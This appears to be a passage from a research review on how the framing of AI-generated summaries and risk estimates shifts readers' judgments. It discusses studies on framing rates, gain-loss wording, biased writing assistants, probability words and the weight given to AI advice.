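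Three OpenAI models labeled each summary as framed or not framed by vote. A linguistics expert labeled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases. Agreement between the experts and the models was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the models had labeled "not framed".

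Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates. If the models call a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate is

0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*).

This correction is reasonable for the dataset as a whole. Using it to compare systems assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes about every system. The 320 expert labels are too few to check this, since they average only about 12 for each of the 27 systems.

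With that caveat, larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed more than the human writers did. Small, older models framed less, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that many of their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Training seems to matter more than size. Models with extra training on BBC articles and their summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. Within a model family, larger models framed slightly less than smaller ones.

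The rate of framing also varied by topic. Human writers framed about 53% of political summaries and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all of the more capable models framed political summaries more often than humans did, and many did the same on health and science, where a reader might expect the most neutral prose.

FIFO doesn't show that the models introduced these frames. An AI summary can count as framed because the article was framed, and a human writer may have removed more of the article's interpretation. Length may also matter, since framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. The summaries come from two collections published in 2024, so these results, too, are for older models.

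### From "detected 94%" to "detects deception"

News about science differs greatly from research papers, where a change of scope may do more damage than a change of tone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied AI summaries that generalize beyond the papers they describe. The deception test that caught 188 of 200 planted answers shows how small edits can produce such a summary.

| Sentence in the summary | What the latest edit removed |
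|---|---|
| The test detected 188 of the 200 deceptive answers that the team planted. | |
| The test detected 94% of deceptive answers in this test set. | The number of cases, and the fact that the team planted them |
| The test detects 94% of deceptive answers. | The limit to this test set |
| The test detects deception. | The misses |

The first edit removes the sample size, since 94% could also be 47 answers out of 50. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 90% to 97% for 188 out of 200, and from about 84% to 98% for 47 out of 50.

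Changing "detected" to "detects" does more than change the framing, because it turns the result of one experiment into a claim about deceptive answers in general. That includes answers a model produces without any prompting from the team, which may be much harder to spot. The data don't support the general claim, so this edit is an error.

The last sentence is the broadest and the hardest to call false, so a fact-checker might pass it after rejecting the third. "The test detects deception" can be true in the same way as "aspirin relieves headaches", which doesn't mean that aspirin always works. A reader can take the sentence to mean almost any success rate.

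Neither of the audits above was designed to catch this. All four sentences sound positive, so comparing their tone would probably show no change, and "detects deception" contains no blame or evaluative language. An auditor would have to compare the scope of each claim with that of its source, meaning which cases are covered and how often the result is said to hold.

Repeated summarizing makes the problem worse. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents wrote literature surveys that other agents then used. If each summary in such a chain has an 80% chance of keeping a given qualification, the qualification has about a 51% chance of surviving three summaries.

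### Frames that come from the source or the question

A faithful summary passes on its source's framing. If a paper's abstract says that a test "detects deception" and a model repeats the phrase, an audit comparing the summary with the abstract will find no error. Language models generate text based on everything in their prompt, so wording in the sources or the user's question can also affect a model's judgments about which method is best or how serious a risk is.

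*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tests how framing affects shopping advice, using a benchmark called FramingBench. The researchers rewrote product comparison articles using 19 techniques from advertising and communication research, while keeping the products' specifications the same. All seven models tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4, changed their rankings, and one technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. An AI system that ranks alignment methods after reading papers by their inventors has a similar task, and the inventors have an incentive to describe their methods favourably. Product specifications could, in principle, settle a ranking, but alignment methods often lack comparable figures, so framing may have more influence on how they are ranked.

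In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) varied headlines about the same events and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Emotional headlines raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so not all of that effect comes from tone. The models rated events as more severe under the emotional headlines even though they also rated those headlines as more misleading than the plain versions.

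Giving the models the article along with the headline reduced the effect on severity by 54% to 80%, but some of the effect remained in all four models. A model that reads whole papers may therefore be less susceptible to framing than one that works from titles and abstracts.

A user's question can introduce a frame too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices like the disease problem, describing the outcomes as either gains or losses. Every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, with the drop ranging from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The difference among Tversky and Kahneman's students was 50 points. Rewording the scenarios while keeping the same frame also changed the size of the effect, by up to 50 points depending on the model.

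The models could also read extra information about the options before choosing. With up to four items, the gap fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but was 66 points for GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than its 60 points without extra information. Most of the extra information counted against the gamble, so some of the improvement may just come from a push toward the safe option.

Research advice rarely involves choosing between a sure thing and a gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a study that is a closer match, in which Zhang and colleagues asked seven models for advice on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The type of recommendation changed in about a third of cases, usually to or from an uncertain answer. A researcher who asks about a test that "misses 6%" might therefore be told "it depends", while a colleague who asks about the same test but says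 it "catches 94%" is told to go ahead.

Some newer models do better on problems of this kind. Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a comparison of 20 models in which Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were sensitive to gain-loss wording, while reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were largely insensitive to it. One plausible reason is that reasoning models state both the gain and the loss in their intermediate steps, as Kühberger did for human readers.

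The same steps can't recover a qualification that the source left out, so the result may not extend to emphasis framing. Using a larger model may not help much with emphasis framing either. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases and found that larger models tended to be less susceptible. In the audit by Alessa and colleagues, however, Gemma-3-27B changed the tone of interviews almost twice as often as Llama-3.2-3B, which is about a ninth of its size.

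Results on anchoring depend so much on the setup that no single figure is useful. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the instructions, the question, how far the anchor was from a reasonable answer and how the analysis handled outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the models' estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all of them show humanlike anchoring, and leave out the many versions that show otherwise.

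A team that asks an AI system whether the risk of deception is above 5% can't tell from published results whether mentioning 5% will raise the estimate, lower it or make no difference. The team could find out for its own model by asking again with 1% and 20% in place of 5%.

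## Does the wording of AI summaries change what readers conclude?

A summary can differ in tone from its source without changing readers' conclusions, so several teams have tested for such changes by giving groups of people different texts and comparing their judgments. Like the purchase experiment with product reviews, most of these experiments found that people's judgments shifted toward the slant of what they read. Few experiments kept the facts the same across texts, so the shifts usually reflect both the wording and what the text included or claimed.

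### Default and slanted summaries of history

The best evidence on AI summaries written without instructions to slant them comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They recruited 1,912 people to match the US population on several characteristics. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first Ethnic Studies departments.

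One group read summaries from Wikipedia. Another read GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the researchers gave the model only the role of historian and teacher. The other two groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions drawn from survey data. The researchers describe all the AI summaries as factually accurate.

Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

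| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time. The figure is about 58% for the liberal summaries, and it would be 50% if the summaries had no effect.

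The default text therefore had about half the effect of text that the researchers deliberately made liberal. The default group's average moved by a tenth of a step and happened to cross 3.5, the halfway point between the moderate and somewhat liberal labels. Shu and colleagues describe this as a move from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes the change sound larger than it is.

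The default result is also less certain than the liberal one. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the *d* of 0.14 runs from about 0.01 to 0.27. When the researchers split readers by ideology, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives, and a Bayesian check found moderate evidence for no effect in each group. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect (−0.17) only on conservatives.

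Wikipedia is not a neutral standard either, so a gap between its readers and GPT-4o's readers shows that the texts lean differently, but not which one is slanted. Comparing the liberal and conservative summaries avoids this problem because the same model wrote both about the same events. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart. But the two summaries could differ in which facts they selected as well as in wording.

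Two events are a small sample, but Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize a wider range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. The default summaries still tended to have a liberal framing, even when the researchers left out the instruction to write as a historian.

### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closer to holding the available information fixed. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

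Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 people saw the twelve results without a summary. According to Xu and colleagues, the summaries contained only information that was already in the results.

Participants rated a practice, such as drinking raw milk, on three six-point scales, one of which ran from harmful to beneficial. The average rating was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 with a benefit summary and 3.05 with a harm summary. Compared with the control group, *d* was about 0.25 for the benefit summary and −0.27 for the harm summary. The gap between the two summaries was 0.76 points, which would matter more to a researcher choosing between two write-ups of the same evidence than either difference from the control group.

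Each summary in the experiment left out one side of the argument, so the experiment varied both selection and stance. Some of the readers' response may have been reasonable, because someone given a summary that lists only benefits might infer, in the way Sher and McKenzie describe, that the harms are minor.

Harm summaries also lowered people's stated likelihood of consuming the product or engaging in the practice by 0.35 points on a six-point scale, while benefit summaries had no significant effect. On the policy question, harm summaries shifted answers by 0.34 points, and benefit summaries again had no significant effect. Xu and colleagues count the 0.34-point shift as movement toward the summary. This is correct only if they reversed the scores, because people who read harm summaries scored lower on a question that the paper describes as measuring support for restrictions.

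A summary's position mattered less than its content. Harm summaries produced an average rating of 2.92 at the top of the page and 3.17 in the middle. Benefit summaries also had a larger effect at the top, but the 0.15-point difference was not statistically significant. Moving the summary had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

Benefit summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic and on those who trusted AI more. But participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so what they read may have affected that rating. About a fifth of participants wrongly reported whether their page had an AI summary. Excluding them did not change the main results, so the summaries seem to influence readers even when they pay little attention to where the text came from.

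### Summaries before and after the evidence

Readers of research advice often see the summary first and the evidence later, if at all. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much that order matters, using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data.

In one study, 278 Americans were asked to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on five-point scales of attitude and purchase intent after reading the seller's description, then again after each of two sources, an AI summary and four customer reviews. Half read the summary first, and the other half read the reviews first.

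Each summary was positive or negative. The researchers took Amazon's real summary and reversed its judgments by hand. For example, a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other. This kept the topics and sentence structure the same but changed the claims, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of wording either.

On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points toward the summary and purchase intent moved 0.61 points. The average hides large differences. The researchers' regression implies the following shifts in attitude for someone with an average prior rating:

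| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that negative summaries are more influential, but the seller's description may have already made people fairly positive, leaving little room for a positive summary to raise their ratings. That would also explain why the gap between positive and negative summaries shrinks when people read the reviews first, since by then half the people have read complaints.

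The researchers attribute the effect of order to anchoring, but a rational reader would also respond less to the summary when it came second. Four detailed reviews contain more information than a one-paragraph summary of customer opinion, so the summary may add little once she has read them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources disagreed, attitudes moved about 0.7 points further toward the reviews than toward the summary.

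The order of the sources is the part of this experiment most relevant to research advice, because everyone had read both by the end. If people who read the same two texts in different orders gave different final ratings, the difference would be due to order alone. But the main test of order measured the change in rating immediately after each source, so it doesn't show how much of the effect remained after people had read both.

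Participants said they relied mainly on the reviews. When they ranked the three sources by helpfulness, the reviews had an average rank of 1.33 and the AI summary had 2.36, slightly worse than the seller's description. In about 28% of cases, the summary moved a participant's rating more than the reviews did, even though the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. In about 5% of cases, participants made the opposite mistake, ranking the summary as more helpful when the reviews had moved their rating more.

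Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. The result is suggestive, but they hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and helpfulness is not the same as influence, since reviews that confirm what a summary reported can be very helpful without changing the reader's rating.

### Do readers notice a missing side?

An experiment with news suggests that many readers can't tell when a text is one-sided, and so may not discount it. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote news stories in four versions, using either neutral or highly emotional language and presenting either several perspectives or only one. The researchers showed each version of one story, about disaster planning and the US emergency agency FEMA, to 45 people. Another 45 read the original.

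Participants rated the article's bias, trustworthiness and imbalance on seven-point scales. Imbalance ratings averaged 5.40 for both the one-sided versions (5.38 and 5.42) and the balanced versions (5.53 and 5.27), so removing the opposing perspective made no difference, on average, to how imbalanced the article seemed.

Emotional language affected readers' feelings more clearly than their judgments. Average disgust rose from 2.62 on a five-point scale with the original article to as much as 3.36 with a rewritten one, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to as much as 3.53. Trustworthiness ratings stayed between 5.20 and 5.44 for all five versions. According to the paper's abstract, emotional language lowered trust, but the emotional versions were rated slightly more trustworthy than the original before participants learned that an AI had rewritten the article.

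The results on disclosure conflict too. According to the abstract, telling people about the AI's involvement modestly improved trust, but in the detailed results, trust fell by 0.26 points.

This study is weak evidence for several reasons. Khatiwada and colleagues recruited participants in batches by condition, so people who read different versions may also have differed in other ways. Readers of the original rated it 5.38 for trustworthiness and 5.33 for imbalance, which suggests that some participants gave high ratings to whatever the question asked about. The groups of 45 were also too small to detect effects like those in the history experiment, since detecting a *d* of 0.14 with 80% probability takes about 800 people per group. The main questions were about the article itself, so the study can't show whether people changed their minds about disaster policy.

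### Writing with a biased assistant

Researchers also use AI while writing, and the model's text can become part of their argument. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied AI-assisted writing in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Across two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences.

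In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group could press the tab key to accept suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favor testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant.

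Participants who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a fixed list of arguments from the AI. New information can't easily explain this second difference, because both groups saw the AI's arguments. The control is imperfect, though, because suggestions that appear as a person types may not match the arguments on the list.

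About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted as well. This suggests that reading the suggestions was enough to change their attitudes, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomized comparison because people chose whether to accept anything.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had measured everyone's attitudes weeks earlier. The attitudes of people with the biased assistant moved toward its position, while those of the control group did not. An earlier study with more than 1,500 participants had a similar result. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with an assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely to write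 a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Yet the suggestions were overt. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

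The researchers expected a warning to help, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. They warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and others immediately after it. Neither warning measurably reduced the shift in participants' attitudes compared with no warning.

This result counts against the idea that people can correct for a bias once they know about it. A general warning doesn't tell readers how large the bias is or which arguments are missing, so they have to guess how far to adjust. But the result doesn't prove that warnings are useless. The second experiment needed at least four groups, which leaves fewer than 300 people in each if the groups were about equal, so it could easily have missed the effect of a warning that removed a fifth of the shift.

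The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily afterwards. If any of these explanations is right, an alignment researcher who lets a model finish sentences in her own memo could be swayed more than one who only reads memo A.

### From public opinion to technical judgment

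The experiments used different scales, but expressing each shift as a share of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Study | What differed from the comparison | Average shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default | GPT-4o's account instead of Wikipedia's | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Shu and colleagues, liberal | A deliberately slanted account instead of Wikipedia's | 0.21 | 5% |
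| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided summary added to a balanced page | 0.38 | 8% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | One-sided suggestions while writing | almost 0.5 | about 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | A positive or negative summary, compared with the reader's previous rating | 0.64 | 16% |

The shifts are larger where the text adds more one-sided content or makes different claims. This pattern gives some reason to expect that changing the wording but not the facts would have a small effect on the average reader, though differences in topic and method could also explain it.

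A small average effect can still change decisions. Suppose an AI summary favors one method for detecting deception and shifts readers toward it by a *d* of 0.14, as the default history summaries did. If half of all researchers would have backed the method after reading a neutral summary, about 56% would back it after reading this one. With a *d* of 0.25, as in the search experiment, about 60% would. If only 10% would otherwise have backed the method, a *d* of 0.14 would raise support to about 13%. These figures assume that judgments follow a bell curve and that researchers back the method when their judgment of it exceeds a fixed threshold.

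The effect also doesn't average out when many researchers read summaries from the same model. If *n* people judge a method independently and their judgments have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in their average is about σ/√*n*. With 50 people that is 0.14σ, as large as the shift from the default summaries. Adding more people reduces the random error but not a shift they all share.

Attitudes on public issues are an imperfect guide to how strongly a researcher would respond to a summary's wording. Whether strikes are appropriate has no correct answer, whereas a deception test has a true detection rate. Once a memo states that the test caught 188 of 200 planted answers, its wording can hardly change a careful reader's estimate of that result. Wording can more easily influence judgments that the data don't settle, such as whether the test would catch unplanted deception or deserves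 another year of work. These judgments are more like the questions in these experiments.

The effect could be larger for researchers, because many people already have opinions about genetically modified food, while a researcher reading about a new training method may have none. The search experiment found that benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. But the effect could also be smaller, because a researcher can open the papers and her project may depend on getting the answer right. The experiment's participants couldn't click on the results, and they spent an average of about 100 seconds on a page with a summary.

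The figure for default summaries may generalize least, because it depends on how far GPT-4o's account of two American protests happened to lean. The same model might lean more, less or not at all when comparing methods for detecting deception, and newer models might lean differently. If a model's summary favored neither method, it would have no slant to influence readers, however easily wording sways them.

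## How does the form of a risk estimate change the judgment made from it?

Even an AI memo that favors neither side has to express its risk estimate in some form. It can describe the same risk as "unlikely", 5%, 1 in 20, between 2% and 10%, or a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong. The 5%, 1 in 20 and 95% versions are logically equivalent, so responding to them differently is an equivalence framing effect. "Unlikely" and the 2% to 10% range contain less information, and readers have to fill in the rest themselves.

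### Words and ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words that way. In the study, 223 volunteers from a university community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

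One group of 65 saw only the sentences. Another group of 67 could also click a button at any time to see the panel's list of meanings. The table gives the share of people in each group whose entire range fell outside the official range.

| Term | Official meaning | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely | above 66% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
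| Unlikely | below 33% | 18.5% | 16.4% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

About half of the readers thought "very unlikely" meant a probability above 10%, even when the definition was one click away. Their best estimates were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones.

The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Budescu and colleagues averaged each person's answers over three sentences per term, so someone whose lowest values were 2%, 2% and 40% would average about 15% and count as wholly outside the range for "very unlikely". They had also reworded four sentences, leaving some with double negatives, such as the statement that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so awkward grammar is probably not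 the main cause.

Printing the numbers next to the words helps somewhat. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, researchers later interviewed 10,000 people in 24 countries and found that 27% interpreted the panel's words as intended. The figure rose to 40% when the numbers were included, so most people still gave a different answer from the one printed in front of them. One of the researchers said that people let their opinions color their interpretations. Some may have reported what they believed about the climate instead of what the panel meant.

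Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared probabilities expressed in words, numbers or both in an experiment with 1,202 people. On all three measures, readers' interpretations matched the intended meaning better with numbers, alone or combined with words, than with words alone.

Probability words can also suggest what to do. In an experiment reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), they conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. A memo that calls a risk "low" may therefore read as advice to go ahead, even if it contains no explicit recommendation.

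The format also affected forecasters' credibility once the outcome was known. People found forecasters who had given a low probability as a number more credible than those who had given it in words if the event happened, and less credible if it did not. An AI system that calls risks "low" instead of giving numbers could therefore gain more trust while things go well and lose more after a failure.

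Even readers who know the official definitions may not learn enough from them. "Unlikely" covers both 2% and 30%, so a team that would release a model at 2% but not at 30% can't decide from that word, or from the range "below 33%".

### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of format on estimates of AI risk comes from a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the results. People recruited online first gave their estimates as percentages, with a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

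The institute then gave the same people up to ten examples of known probabilities, including the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

The answers given as percentages are 750,000 and 600,000 times as high as those given as odds. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A cost-benefit analysis of safety research could reach opposite conclusions depending on which answer it used.

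This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of odds, because people saw the examples at the same time as the new format and were answering for the second time. The examples probably made a large difference. When the institute later removed the lowest ones, several people chose the lowest number that remained. That could be anchoring, but Karger points out that they may have meant only that they considered the risk very low. Some may also have inferred from a list of rare events that the researchers expected a tiny number.

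Percentages may distort answers in the other direction. People often answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is a high estimate for something they consider barely possible. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

Two more groups would help explain the gap. One could answer in percentages after seeing the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%. The other could answer in odds without examples. Until someone runs that comparison, the survey is good evidence that the way of asking matters enormously, but not that odds produce better estimates than percentages.

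Format also affects how large a disagreement looks. During the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 6% to 3%, while superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. A writer could report that the gap had halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, or that the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger thinks the two groups converged little if one cares about the ratio.

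The same improvement can also look small as a change in success rate and large as a change in failure rate. If a new version of a deception test catches 97% of deceptive answers instead of 94%, its success rate rises by three percentage points and its failure rate halves. People tend to judge the same record more favorably when they read about successes rather than failures, as with the basketball player described by the shots he made. But that player made 40% of his shots, and the effect could be larger or smaller for a test that almost always succeeds.

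### How far should an estimate move the reader?

Researchers measure how much people rely on advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will deceive users in some serious way. An AI-written memo puts the risk at 2%, and she revises her estimate to 6%. The weight she gave the memo is (6 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the memo and 1 if she had adopted its estimate.

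It is tempting to conclude that the 2% anchored her, but 0.5 may be exactly right. Treat each estimate as the truth plus a random error that averages zero. If her errors have variance σ₁², the AI's have variance σ₂², and the two are independent, then putting weight *w* on the advice produces a final estimate with error variance

(1 − *w*)²σ₁² + *w*²σ₂².

This is smallest when *w* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). If the two estimates are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and averaging them reduces the typical error by about 29%. If the AI's typical error is half hers, the best weight is 0.8, and she should have moved further than she did.

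The researcher and the AI system may have read the same papers, so their errors may not be independent. If they are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for each estimate is still 0.5, but averaging reduces the typical error by only about 5%.

The form of the numbers can also change the weight. Written as odds, 10% and 2% are 1 in 10 and 1 in 50. A researcher who splits the difference between 10 and 50 settles on 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, which gives the 2% estimate a weight of 0.83. She meant to treat the two estimates equally, as did the colleague who chose 6%.

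Averaging isn't always the right rule either. Suppose the researcher and the AI system both started at 20%, and independent pieces of evidence led the researcher to lower the estimate to 10% and the AI system to lower it to 2%. By Bayes' rule, the combined risk is about 0.9%, which is below both estimates, and the weight of advice is 1.14.

Movement toward advice does not by itself prove anchoring. Stronger proof would be that people move their estimates toward an uninformative number, which should get zero weight. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, the two numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so participants gave the wheel's number a weight of about 0.36. A similar experiment could show alignment researchers a random percentage before they estimate the risk of deception. Another approach is to measure the accuracy of both the researchers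 and the AI system, and check whether the researchers rely on the system more than its accuracy justifies.

### What the pathology study measured

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages again with predictions from a working AI system that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

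The AI system reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a cutoff for one kind of DNA sequencing. By this measure, following the AI system changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 29. A tool can therefore improve numerical estimates while introducing more errors than it corrects in the yes-or-no decisions based on them.

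The study reports an average reliance on the AI system of 0.51, with 0.48 for unhurried estimates and 0.54 under the countdown. This is a variant of the weight of advice that uses absolute distances:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The two measures agree when the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice. They differ when someone moves away from the advice. If the researcher in the earlier example had gone from 10% to 18% after reading the AI's estimate of 2%, her weight of advice would be −1, but her reliance score would be 0.33. Random variation between an expert's two estimates can therefore look like reliance on the AI. Nobody in the study made a second estimate without seeing the AI's advice.

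Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The coefficients were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction, which they interpret as moderate anchoring.

But the AI's prediction could have a positive coefficient even if every expert ignored it. If experts make their second estimates by looking at the image afresh, those estimates will be related to the true percentage, and so is the AI's prediction. If the first estimate and the prediction were equally accurate and all the errors were unrelated, their coefficients would be equal, each somewhat less than 0.5. Experts probably repeat some of their own mistakes, which would raise the coefficient on the first estimate.

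The increase in reliance under time pressure doesn't prove bias either. Without AI, the experts' typical error was about 13% larger under the countdown, so they had good reason to rely more on a system whose accuracy didn't fall. The formula for the best weight implies that someone who should give the advice a weight of 0.48 without the countdown should give it 0.54 with the countdown, which matches the change in the study's scores. The exact match is partly luck, because the reliance score isn't a true weight of advice, but anchoring isn't needed to explain a rise of this size.

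### A verdict without a probability

An AI system may give a verdict without a number, which leaves nothing to enter as "advice" in the formula. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies how people respond to such verdicts when they don't know the data-generating process (DGP), that is, how the messages they receive relate to the truth.

In the experiment, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The assistant gave the first message whenever its model estimated a probability above 50%, so estimates of 51% and 99% produced the same message.

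About half of the participants received no information about the assistant's accuracy. The others were told that it was right about 76% of the time (83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21). The two groups revised their estimates in much the same way. One reason may be that the disclosure hardly changed what people believed. Those who had received the figures later put the assistant's accuracy at 68% on average, and the others put it at 67%.

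The next table compares people's average revisions with those Bayes' rule gives for the disclosed accuracy rates. The starting points in the second and fourth rows are the midpoints of ten-point ranges.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Assistant's verdict | Average final estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | 69% |
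| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | 23% |

People who were nearly certain changed their estimates more than the rule prescribes when the assistant contradicted them, and people who were unsure changed theirs less than it prescribes. The larger changes may have been reasonable. The calculation assumes that people's first estimates were well calibrated, but only 62% of those estimates were on the correct side of 50%, so participants who felt certain had reason to doubt themselves. The calculation also assumes that, once the true age is known, the assistant's errors are unrelated to the participant's, but they may well have made similar mistakes because both judged the same photographs.

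When the assistant agreed with people who were already at 90% or above, they moved by less than one percentage point on average. Kovach and colleagues estimate that "More likely Over 21" stopped having an effect at about 62%, and "More likely Under 21" at about 31%. After an "Over 21" verdict, participants below 62% moved about halfway to that figure on average, and those above it did not move. They seem to have treated the verdict as a minimum for their estimate. But individuals varied, and only 47% showed a clear threshold of their own.

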